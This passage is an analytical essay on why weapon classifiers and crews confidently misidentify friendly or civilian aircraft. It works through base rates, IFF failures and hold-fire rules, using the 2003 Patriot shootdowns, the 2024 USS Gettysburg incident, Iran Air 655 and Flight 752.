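Some confident errors come from inputs unlike any in the developers' data. Lakkaraju and colleagues describe a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour alone separates the two in the training pictures, so the classifier may learn to rely on it and then label a white dog a cat with high confidence. Suppose that every friendly jet in a battery's training data flew home fast and high, while every cruise missile flew low and slowly. A damaged jet returning low and slowly would look like a cruise missile. Its echo might contain features that distinguish it, but the software could classify the training examples correctly without using them. Neural networks can also be overconfident on more ordinary inputs; *Beyond Confidence* (2026) describes the problem in models that look for software defects.

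A category can also be too broad. Suppose engineers do not know which anti-radiation missiles the enemy has, so they try to cover them all with a rule that counts anything flying faster than 200 metres per second and descending towards the radar as a missile. If a friendly jet descends towards the radar at 220 metres per second, the software labels it a missile because the rule is wrong, even though the software has applied it correctly. After a Patriot shot down a British Tornado in 2003, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) described the system's criteria for anti-radiation missiles as "very broad".

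Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, warns of the same problem in software that detects computer break-ins. A more general pattern catches more variations of an attack but also raises the risk of false alarms. He gives the example of calling everything with a large red nose a clown, which finds all the clowns but also misclassifies Rudolph the reindeer.

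Software can also be confidently wrong because it treats missing or outdated information as evidence. Suppose an aircraft's flight path makes it equally likely to be a friend or a hostile, and the aircraft does not answer an IFF query. In Ralston's invented figures, silence is 2.25 times as likely from a hostile as from a friend, which raises the probability of a hostile to 69%. If the designers had assumed that silence was 100 times as likely from a hostile, the software would report 99%. Similarly, if headquarters added a flight an hour ago but the battery still has the earlier schedule, the software may count the flight's absence as evidence that the aircraft is hostile.

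Finally, the software may use the wrong base rate, which is how common each kind of object is. If half the tracks on a test range are missiles and half are friendly jets, a classifier tuned there might learn that a certain flight path belongs to a missile 99% of the time. Over a busy friendly airfield, where missiles are rare, the same path might usually belong to a jet. The software can make this mistake even when every object looks as it did in testing.

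### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

The base rate can have a large effect, as it did in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, among about 41,000 coalition sorties (flights by a single aircraft). It gave the ratio as 4,000 friends to one enemy, although its counts work out to about 4,600 to one.

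Take an illustrative classifier that flags 99.9% of missiles and wrongly flags 0.01% of friendly aircraft, or 1 in 10,000. Let $d$ be the share of missiles it flags, $f$ the share of friends it flags, and $r$ the number of friends for each missile. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged object is a missile is

$$P(\text{missile} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{d}{d + rf}$$

If the designers assume equal numbers of missiles and friends, $r$ is 1:

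$$\frac{0.999}{0.999 + 0.0001} \approx 0.9999$$

The system therefore reports 99.99% confidence whenever it flags something. With 4,000 friends for each missile, the true figure is much lower:

$$\frac{0.999}{0.999 + 4{,}000 \times 0.0001} = \frac{0.999}{1.399} \approx 0.71$$

The classifier wrongly flags only 1 in 10,000 friendly aircraft as missiles. Among 40,000 friendly aircraft and 10 missiles, it therefore flags about 4 friendly aircraft and nearly all 10 missiles, so about 4 in every 14 flagged objects are friendly. A confidence threshold of 0.95, or even 0.999, stops none of these errors, because the system reports 99.99% confidence for all of them.

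To make 95% of flagged objects missiles at the same ratio, the false-alarm rate would have to satisfy

$$f = \frac{d(1-0.95)}{0.95\,r} = \frac{0.999 \times 0.05}{0.95 \times 4{,}000} \approx 0.000013$$

That is about one friend in 76,000. Better missile detection would hardly help. If the classifier caught every missile but still wrongly flagged one friend in 10,000, the true figure would remain about 71%.

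Axelsson reached a similar result for computer security. He imagined a small network that produced a million log records a day, of which 20 came from break-ins. Even if the detector caught every break-in, with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 only two-thirds of its alarms would be real. He doubted that detectors could keep the rate that low and still catch most attacks.

When the true ratio is known, the reported probability is easy to correct. In the example, a flag multiplies the odds of a missile by 0.999/0.0001, or 9,990. Even starting odds become 9,990 to 1, and starting odds of 1 to 4,000 become about 2.5 to 1, a probability of 71%. Flores and colleagues give a general formula for this correction. It is often needed in medicine, where developers deliberately train many models on a more even mix of sick and healthy patients than doctors see. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental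 Prior Update* (2026) also notes that the ratio between the old and new proportions can directly update the probabilities.

The correction works only if nothing but the class proportions has changed. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) defines this kind of shift as one in which each class keeps the same distribution of features. If a larger share of friendly jets have dead transponders in wartime than in testing, the false-alarm rate may rise as well, and the corrected probability will still be too high.

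Even an accurate correction might not save a friendly jet. At a corrected probability of 71%, the battery would hold fire if the threshold were 95%. But it would still fire at the 66% threshold, which came from the losses assumed earlier for a possible anti-radiation missile.

The ratio of 4,000 to 1 is also only a rough guide to what the batteries observed, because some sorties never came near a battery, while others passed several and produced many tracks. With about 60 Patriot fire units in the theatre, the Defense Science Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. If there were two million, and ten batteries observed each of the nine missiles, the ratio would be about 22,000 to 1, and only 31% of the classifier's flags would be correct. The false-alarm rate would also have to be measured per observation, and might differ greatly from the rate per sortie.

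The ratio of friendly aircraft to missiles also changes from minute to minute. If early-warning sensors have just detected a launch, there might be only ten friendly aircraft in view for each missile, and a flag from the same classifier would have a 99.9% probability of being right. A battery that used the monthly average would put that probability at 71% and, with a 95% threshold, hold fire during a real attack.

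## The 2003 Patriot shootdowns

Patriot batteries went into the 2003 invasion of Iraq to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board, though they could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles. They nevertheless shot down two friendly jets that their crews had mistaken for missiles, killing three men.

### The Tornado

Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710 was the second of two jets returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time, after a mission over Iraq that had gone to plan. It was keeping to the published speeds and heights for the return. At about 18,000 feet the pilot began what McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, calls a combat landing, in which an aircraft stays high until it is close to the base and then dives towards the runway.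 As the descent began, the jet's flight path met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile.

The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. An IFF query got no response. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile killed the aircraft's pilot and navigator instantly. The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts the time from classification to impact at three minutes.

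US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the misidentification on a failed transponder. It found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, as American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported. The RAF held its own board of inquiry. According to the Ministry of Defence summary, that board named eight contributory factors:

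1. **Classification criteria.** They covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board thought they should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq.
2. **Rules of engagement.** They were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing in self-defence at a friendly aircraft with the wrong label.
3. **Firing doctrine and training.** The Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised on generic threats, with little attention to Iraqi ones or to false alarms.
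4. **Autonomous operation.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery.
5. **Patriot's IFF procedures.** The battery could send encrypted queries (Mode 4), but it did not have the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.
6. **The Tornado's IFF.** It had a fault that the aircrew did not know about.
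7. **Routing and airspace control.** The return procedures took no account of where the Patriot batteries were or where their missiles were likely to fly.
8. **Instructions to aircrew.** The guidance on flying without IFF was misleading.

The IFF fault was hard to notice. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before engine start and found it working. A British missile unit that regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft reported no problem, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the jet had answered any IFF query during the mission. It thought the most likely explanation was a type of power failure that might not trigger a cockpit warning. Procedures existed for returning without IFF, but a crew could use them only if they knew the IFF had failed.

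McCarthy suggests that the missile unit may never have queried the jet, or may not have noticed that it didn't reply. If so, people on the ground assumed the IFF worked because no one had reported a problem. When the jet was flying home, Patriot's software treated the lack of a reply as evidence that it was a missile.

The software and the crew may also have counted the same missing IFF reply twice. Patriot used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for recognising a hostile missile, and the RAF board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification. By The Cove's account, the battery then queried the track again before firing. A second query to a dead transponder gives almost no new information, but its failure looks like confirmation. In Ralston's invented figures, one missing reply raises the probability that a track is hostile from 50% to 69%. Treating a second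 missing reply as independent evidence would raise it to 84%.

Better information was available elsewhere. According to The Cove, the lead Tornado's IFF was working, so a crew with the full air picture might have seen that their "missile" was one of a pair of jets. The RAF board thought a wider picture would probably have helped the crew recognise ZG710 as friendly. McCarthy doubts that they could have obtained it by voice in time, because messages through the neighbouring battery took too long, so it would have had to be on their screens already.

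The board also found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew had no warning that the label was wrong or likely to change.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. Hawley writes that commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before each engagement.

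The measure was in force on 2 April, when two US Navy F/A-18s passed near Karbala, in central Iraq, while returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what happened, based on a Central Command summary. One Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the battalion's command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front also detected a missile and concluded that it was aimed at the battery and the unit they were defending. Operators in all three places became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

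The officer directing the battle at the command centre then gave an order that Hawley quotes as "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher engaged the target as soon as it came off standby. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the jets, died.

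According to the Post, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which would make the shot deliberate. Riggs (2004) supports Hawley's version in *Blue On Blue*, an investigation for a Dallas television station. Riggs had been embedded with the battalion earlier in the war, but relied on unnamed sources for the events of that night. These sources also described an order to make the launchers ready, which set off an automated launch of two missiles.

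According to those sources, the display was unusually convincing. The crew had seen many false missile tracks before, but this one looked different. It showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery's own position, and it indicated that several batteries were tracking the same object. An operator could have pressed a tab to see whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone could check.

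Unlike a confidence threshold, standby blocked every shot, however certain the software was, until a person lifted it. The safeguard failed when someone lifted it. The director expected to make another decision after the launchers were ready, but automatic mode did not require one. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have readied the launchers but left an operator to decide whether to fire.

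### An aircraft or a phantom

The accounts disagree about what the radars detected near Karbala. The Defense Science Board says that Patriot classified a real aircraft as a ballistic missile, and Central Command also says in its summary that the operators mistook the jet for one. Hawley says the radars produced a false track, later attributed to electromagnetic interference. In his version, the interceptor flew towards this nonexistent object, switched on its own seeker for the final approach and found the F/A-18, which was "simply in the wrong place at the wrong time". Hawley has never believed that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged a jet.

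Electronic interference may have contributed to the shootdown of the American fighter, according to a history of the campaign by the Army's missile-defence command. The history, described in the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, reports that signals from the mass of electronic equipment on the battlefield interfered with one another. Riggs saw false missile tracks on the battalion's screens in Kuwait before the invasion. On one occasion an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down an F-18.

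*An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* proposes a mechanism that would make both accounts partly right, though Postol presents it as a guess. He argues that two similar radars in the same operating mode can produce a false ballistic-missile track when both are tracking one aircraft. If a radar picks up an echo of its neighbour's pulse instead of its own, it will calculate the wrong distance from the delay, and the software may place an object where there is none. The false missile track would then come from a real jet.

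Riggs reported that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so investigators may never settle the question. The Defense Science Board says of the war's friendly-fire incidents in general that there is often "insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure".

The answer would affect which precautions could have worked. If the system had mislabeled the jet's real track, the speed should have exposed the mistake, because a fighter is much slower than a ballistic missile. If the track was a phantom with a missile's speed and path, checking the speed would have made the crew more confident. In that case the classifier's label fit the track data, and better criteria for identifying missiles would not have revealed that the track was false.

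Some evidence suggests that a check could work. According to Riggs, another Patriot battery about 100 miles farther south was tracking the lead F/A-18 when its symbol changed from "unknown" to a ballistic missile. The crew there had more time, and despite orders to launch, officers stopped to examine the flight data. Whatever the data showed, they did not fire, which saved the jet.

### Why two batteries were little better than one

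The operators near Karbala had reason to be reassured when two batteries agreed. Suppose each battery produces a convincing false missile track on one night in 1,000. If these errors are independent, both batteries will produce one on the same night only once in a million nights. But if the same interference always causes both errors, the batteries will agree on a false missile once in 1,000 nights. In this hypothetical case, wrongly assuming independence makes false agreement seem a thousand times rarer than it is.

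These batteries used the same kind of system in the same electronic clutter, so independent errors were a poor assumption. Under Postol's theory, that assumption would be badly wrong, because the false track appears only when a second radar is tracking the aircraft. The second radar would therefore help cause the error it seemed to confirm.

The command centre's agreement added even less evidence, because its staff relied on data from the batteries when they confirmed the track as a missile.

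### What the Defense Science Board found

In a third friendly-fire incident involving Patriot, the pilot of a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile system. Nobody was hurt, according to the US Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004).

The Defense Science Board reviewed all three incidents and named three shortfalls. One was Mode 4 IFF, which "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it. It pointed out that with millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, even a very rare failure could kill someone.

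Another problem was the lack of a shared picture of the sky. The communication links between Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships, and the ability to match tracks from their different sensors, were "simply not there", though people tended to assume that these systems routinely exchanged data and agreed on which track was which. A battery's closest connection was to its own battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes weak.

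The remaining shortfall was in Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software. The system was largely automatic, which suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to a war with 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. The reviewers wanted operators to have more involvement and control.

They did not think Patriot had failed at its main job. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths. According to the Army history described by the Arms Control Association, crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage one short-range Iraqi rocket, the FROG-7. A general instruction to wait for more data would have been much more dangerous against that rocket than against a descending Tornado.

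### Where a hold-fire rule would have acted

An ordinary hold-fire rule works only if a report of doubt reaches someone or something that can stop the shot. The table lists the steps in both cases.

| Step | What was reported, and to whom | Would the rule have held fire? |
|---|---|---|
| **Tornado:** IFF fails | Nothing, to the aircrew | No |
| Software classifies the jet | A firm missile symbol, to the battery crew | No |
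| Battery sends a Mode 4 query | No reply, to the battery crew | Only if silence counts as doubt |
| Mode 1 and the data link are unavailable | No further evidence, to the battery crew | Only if missing checks count as doubt |
| **F/A-18:** missile track appears | A firm missile symbol, to the batteries and command centre | No |
| Second battery detects a missile | Apparent confirmation, to the command centre | No |
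| Director orders launchers to ready | A target still labelled as a missile, to the automatic system | No |
| Interceptors are in flight | Possible conflicting data, to anyone who looked | Only if someone noticed in time |

The software never marked the missile label as uncertain, so a ban on engaging "unknown" tracks would not have applied to either target. A "weapons tight" order would not have stopped the shots either. The Cove says that the Tornado's battery was already under that order, and the wrong label supplied the hostile identification that it requires.

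Treating the lack of an IFF reply as uncertainty would have saved the Tornado. It would also have left the battery defenceless against anti-radiation missiles, which never reply to IFF queries.

A more promising rule would have forbidden a battery to fire on its own authority unless it had a data link and a full set of IFF codes. Someone could have checked for both before any target appeared, and the rule would not have depended on the software's confidence. McCarthy recommends something similar, that the Army reconsider whether batteries should operate autonomously at all where friendly aircraft greatly outnumber threats.

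The drawback is that an isolated battery could not have defended itself against a real attack. The Cove notes that the coalition did not know at the time what Iraq's crewed aircraft could do. The risk looks small in hindsight, because anti-radiation missiles usually come from aircraft and the Iraqi air force stayed on the ground.

People had doubts about Patriot, even though the software reported no uncertainty about these tracks. Riggs describes a battalion commander demanding that Raytheon's representative explain the false missiles. According to an internal Army report he quotes, a battery in Jordan had seen the same problem before the invasion, but this information never reached the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. A threshold on each track's confidence cannot take into account a general suspicion that the system is showing false targets, but a commander can act on one,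 for example by requiring a speed check before every launch.

The day after White's death, according to Riggs's sources, the crew of the battery that had shot him down saw 15 tracks displayed as ballistic missiles at once while out of contact with the command centre. The crew had authority to fire, but the officers no longer trusted the system and held back. The sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

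This incident and the escape of the lead F/A-18 are the best evidence from the war that a crew could hold fire despite a confident label. Both accounts come from unnamed sources in one news report. Official inquiries focused on the shots crews fired, so nobody knows how often crews decided not to fire.

The last chance to save White came after launch, when an operator could still have aborted the interceptors. A US Army board of inquiry concluded that the operators had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley calls that conclusion hindsight bias and thinks the reprimand was unwarranted. The Washington Post reported that Central Command decided no disciplinary action was justified. Even if the Army board was right about the evidence, someone had to find it and act on it while the interceptors were in the air.

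### Better identification or more abstention?

These cases are arguably about bad identification and have little to do with abstention. A working transponder would have saved the Tornado, and narrower criteria might have too. The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the RAF board's findings, recommended a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure and a positive test of each aircraft's IFF after take-off. The published recommendations do not include a confidence threshold.

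This account of what went wrong with the Tornado is largely right. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1 in 100 friendly aircraft fails to answer IFF, and that 1 in 10,000 of those silent aircraft is then fired on. Over two million observations of friendly aircraft, a battery would fire at a friend about twice. Making IFF ten times as reliable would cut that to 0.2. Raising a confidence threshold would change nothing if the software gave every missile label the same certainty, so an engineer with a limited budget would start with the transponder.

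The objection is a weaker reason to ignore abstention. A hold-fire rule is meant to be a safeguard when identification fails, as it did with the Tornado. Better IFF would make such failures rarer, but it would not make the rule more likely to work when they occur. The Defense Science Board apparently did not expect repairs to be enough, because it also asked for measures such as safe return corridors.

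Narrower criteria are safe only if intelligence about the enemy is good. If engineers had fitted them closely to the missiles Iraq was known to have, and Iraq had acquired another type, the battery might have failed to recognise it. And if Hawley is right about the phantom track, neither narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles nor a better transponder would have saved White, because the battery launched the interceptor at the phantom track and not at his aircraft.

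Some critics wanted a blunter restriction. One, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, said that with the Iraqi air force grounded, there was "no reason ever to fire at an airplane". Both crews could have agreed and still fired, because neither thought its target was an aeroplane. To protect the jets, the restriction would have had to forbid firing at objects that the system labelled as missiles, but the batteries were there to stop missiles.

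### From written rules to learned ones

In 2003, Patriot followed rules that engineers had written, so the shootdowns cannot show how often a machine-learning classifier would mistake a jet for a missile, or which jets would be at risk. They are better evidence about the equipment and people around a classifier. A dead transponder or a phantom track would corrupt a learned system's input just as it corrupted Patriot's. A launcher that fires as soon as it becomes ready will do so whether the target's label came from written rules or a learned model.

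Hawley similarly argues that past experience remains relevant as technology improves, because operators of newer systems still have to supervise automation that usually works and step in when it does not. The Tornado case had practical relevance for the Australian Army, which was about to introduce a different air-defence system, NASAMS. The Cove considered the automation similar enough to draw lessons on training, communications and IFF checks.

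The comparison is weakest for the classifier itself. Engineers had written down the Patriot's criteria for identifying a missile, so the RAF board could say that they were too broad. McCarthy notes that the crew could have entered narrower ones by hand if headquarters had told them to. A neural network has no list of speeds and descent angles that count as a missile. If one misclassified a landing jet as a missile, investigators would have to run tests to find which features caused the error, and engineers could not correct it by typing in a new limit.

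A learned classifier might also have done better. If its training data had included many combat landings at Ali Al Salem, it could have learned to recognise a descending Tornado even without an IFF reply. It would normally have produced a score as well as a label, and a hold-fire rule could have used that score. But the Patriot inquiries don't show whether the score would have been low enough to stop the shot.

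## Shootdowns in which the crew supplied the certainty

The Patriot crews of 2003 fired at tracks that their screens firmly labelled as missiles. In the December 2024 shootdown by the cruiser USS Gettysburg, however, the ship's screens showed two returning American jets as "unknown", and the crew decided that they were cruise missiles. A hold-fire rule is designed to pass doubtful cases like this to a human, but the human can still misidentify the target.

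### The Gettysburg shootdown

Gettysburg was the air-defence ship for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The US Navy had sent both to the Red Sea to fight the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen that was attacking ships there. Air Force Times, which quotes the Navy's investigation at length, reports that Houthi forces had tried to hit Navy ships more than 200 times since October 2023.

The cruiser's and carrier's crews had little practice working together. Investigators found that Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of the group, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. It rejoined the group in the Red Sea on 18 December, three days before the shootdown. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a shortage of refuelling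 ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days before the deployment. Gettysburg's crew took no part in planning the strikes on Yemen that the carrier's jets flew on the night of 21 December, and many on watch did not know when or by what route the jets would return.

The ship recognised friendly aircraft mainly through IFF and Link 16, a radio network over which each friendly aircraft reports its own position and identity. Both had been failing for weeks. Link 16 was down completely from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. that evening. Sailors said the IFF display sometimes showed old replies or left out encrypted ones, and that the system sometimes failed to match replies with the tracks that the group's ships and aircraft shared.

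The Houthis responded to the strikes sooner than the crew expected. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* cites a US official as saying that the strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones around that time. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships, which surprised Gettysburg's captain so much that he called his superiors about it.

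The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch then changed in the combat information centre, from which the crew runs the ship's defences, and that the new operators did not know IFF was malfunctioning. Because a helicopter was landing on the cruiser, the crew had to reduce the main radar's coverage until shortly before the shots. The radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. Some messages about returning aircraft went unacknowledged, and observers on Gettysburg believed all the friendly jets had landed.

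At least three F/A-18 Super Hornets were still in the air. The first was a tanker approaching the carrier. Its pilot and weapon systems officer saw Gettysburg launch a missile and assumed it was meant for a drone, until it changed course towards them. They ejected just before it hit, and rescuers pulled both from the water. About a minute later, Gettysburg fired at a second jet, which had recently taken fuel from the first. Its crew lit the afterburners and nearly ejected before the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them. The ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire.

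Published accounts disagree about the time of the launches. Air Force Times gives 11:25 to 11:26 p.m., apparently in Zulu time (UTC). That would be 2:25 a.m. on 22 December in Yemen, which explains why the Navy uses the later date. TWZ's "shortly before 2 a.m. local time" does not match, but would be closer if the ship's clocks were only two hours ahead of Zulu.

The accounts also differ on how the second jet survived. Associated Press' *Takeaways from the Navy's investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign* reports that the ship stopped the missile shortly before impact, while the aircrew saw its motor burn out before it passed them and exploded in the water. Both could be true, because a missile would keep flying after the ship disabled it. If the ship did disable it, someone aboard probably realised the mistake while the missile was in flight.

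### How "unknown" became "missile"

The jets appeared on the ship's screen as "unknown", a fair label given that IFF and Link 16 were both unreliable. It is unclear whether software or an operator assigned it. Despite the label, the crew took the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles.

In the Tornado shootdown, Patriot's software counted the missing IFF reply as evidence of a missile. On Gettysburg, the equipment did not determine what the jet was, and the crew appear to have made much the same inference. The investigation blamed "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working, along with distractions on watch. The belief that every friendly jet had landed would also have made the crew more likely to infer a missile.

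A calculation with invented figures shows how much difference such beliefs can make. Suppose that a contact's speed, height and path are 20 times as likely from a jet coming in to land as from a cruise missile. If the pieces of evidence are independent, the odds that the contact is a friend are

$$\frac{P(\text{friend})}{P(\text{missile})} = \text{starting odds} \times \frac{P(\text{no reply} \mid \text{friend})}{P(\text{no reply} \mid \text{missile})} \times 20$$

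An operator who knows that jets are still out might start with even odds that the contact is a friend. One who thinks they have all landed might allow a 1% chance, which is odds of 1 to 99. The middle term depends on the IFF equipment. A missile never replies. If IFF is working, a friend might fail to reply 2% of the time, so the term is 0.02. If the ship's equipment is not receiving replies, silence is equally likely from a friend and a missile, so the term is 1.

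| What the operator believes | Starting odds of a friend | IFF term | Probability of a missile |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jets still out, IFF broken | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| Jets still out, IFF working | 1 | 0.02 | 71% |
| All jets landed, IFF broken | 1/99 | 1 | 83% |
| All jets landed, IFF working | 1/99 | 0.02 | 99.6% |

All four operators see the same screen. The one with two false beliefs is almost certain that a landing jet is a missile, even though its flight path is strong evidence that it isn't. Correcting either belief alone would bring the probability below a 95% threshold, but not below the 66% threshold derived earlier from the assumed losses for a missile aimed at a battery. The threshold might reasonably be lower still for a ship with hundreds of sailors aboard.

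An honest crew under orders to hold fire when uncertain could therefore have fired on both jets, because they would not have felt uncertain. Their mistake would have been a confident error in the same sense as a classifier's. But a classifier outputs its confidence as a number that a rule can test before launch, and crews are usually not asked to record theirs.

Doubt can also disappear as people pass a judgment along. The strike group's staff saw the first sign of serious trouble at 11:25, when the group's military lawyer noticed "blue tracks", which mark friendly forces, where someone had earlier identified an anti-ship cruise missile. Staff who had seen only that earlier identification could not have known that the contact was "unknown" at first.

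### Whether anyone could have stopped it

After the lawyer's observation, someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Word spread that the ship might be firing on friendly aircraft. The battle watch captain, an officer overseeing the engagement, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Calls to cease fire were ignored or unheard, according to TWZ.

An earlier order would probably not have saved the first jet. Gettysburg fired both missiles within about a minute, so an order after three or four minutes would have come too late to stop either one. The delay mattered most for the third Super Hornet, which the ship had also targeted. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators thought the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second shot, but the admiral had only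 about a minute to do so.

Investigators concluded that, before the first launch, people on watch across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". The operators should have recognized from "multiple data points" that the aircraft were friendly. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames poor joint training, a lack of cohesion, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators faulted the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. Investigators also called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent".

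These findings are strong evidence that the shootdown was avoidable, but weaker evidence that the captain could have avoided it alone. Information available somewhere in the strike group had not necessarily reached him, and investigators also found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. The Navy blacked out much of the report, so outsiders cannot check which data points were on which screens before the launch. Hawley's complaint about hindsight after the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown could apply here too.

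If the operators on watch had known that IFF was faulty, they would have had less reason to treat a missing reply as a sign of a threat. Unlike the Tornado's crew, sailors on Gettysburg had seen the IFF faults many times, but they had not properly reported them up the chain of command. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown, but that is hard to reconcile with the faults it lists.

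A fault on the ship is also easier to detect than a fault on one aircraft, because a ship that cannot receive transponder replies loses them from every friendly aircraft at once. A failed transponder affects only one jet, which may then look like an enemy. But Gettysburg's faults were intermittent, so the crew may have seen enough normal replies to think the system was working.

### What a hold-fire rule could have done

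If software had controlled the missiles under a rule against engaging "unknown" tracks, it would have held fire on both jets. The case is therefore some evidence against the argument that hold-fire rules fail. Gettysburg's screens still showed the jets as "unknown" despite faulty equipment, a real attack under way and friendly aircraft returning, which are the conditions where fratricide occurs.

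The rule would then have referred the jets to the crew, which would have misidentified them. An instruction to "ask a human" relies on the human either to identify the object or to admit that nobody knows what it is. Gettysburg's crew instead replaced existing uncertainty with a wrong identification.

A stricter rule against firing at any "unknown" contact would have saved the Super Hornet, but the ship might have been lost. The cruise missiles that the group shot down that night could not have answered IFF or reported their positions over Link 16 either, so they would presumably have appeared as unknown contacts until someone judged from their flight paths that they were missiles. A crew has to be free to make that judgment, and that freedom also allowed this crew to mistake the jets for missiles.

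A narrower rule might have required crews to disregard the lack of a reply while the ship's IFF is faulty. In the invented example, this would have lowered the probability of a missile from 99.6% to 83%. The crew would then have needed another source of evidence to meet a 95% threshold, such as a call to the carrier asking whether any jets were still out. But they could have applied the rule only if someone had told them about the fault. The Navy has since funded software fixes for the ships' combat systems.

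### Iran Air 655: the correct data were on board

Gettysburg's equipment failed to recognise friendly aircraft. In 1988 another American cruiser, USS Vincennes, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner that its equipment was tracking correctly. The shootdown was not fratricide, but it shows that a crew can confidently misidentify an aircraft even when the computer has it right.

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the Airbus, killing all 290 people aboard. The US Navy's formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared what the crew said they had seen with the ship's recordings. The recordings showed that the Airbus had been climbing steadily along its assigned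 route and sending a civilian transponder code. Operators had reported that it was descending and speeding up towards the ship, and that it had sent a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

Fogarty's team thought the military code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport, because the operator had probably left the IFF query set to that range. A similar mistake could not explain the reported descent, because the recorded altitudes rose throughout. The team suggested that stress had played a part, and that crew members had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected.

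The displays made that easier. The large screens in front of the captain did not show a target's height. Operators had to read it from a smaller display and compare successive figures to work out whether the aircraft was climbing. The investigation recommended adding height to the large screens and looking at ways to show whether a target was climbing or descending.

A confidence threshold in the tracking software would not have helped on Vincennes, because the software correctly tracked the aircraft's climb. The error came from the crew, so keeping a human in charge of the launch, the usual remedy for an overconfident machine, did not prevent the shootdown. An automatic check might have caught the error by warning the captain that the crew's reports of a descent contradicted the recorded altitudes.

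### Flight 752: a wrong heading

Early on 8 January 2020, a mobile missile unit near Tehran shot down another civilian airliner, Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, minutes after take-off, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq hours earlier, and its air defences were expecting retaliation.

Iran's accident investigators found in their final report, issued in March 2021, that the unit had moved during the night and that its crew had not properly realigned the system with north. The system's headings were wrong by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was climbing away to the northwest, but to the operator it seemed to be approaching Tehran from the southwest.

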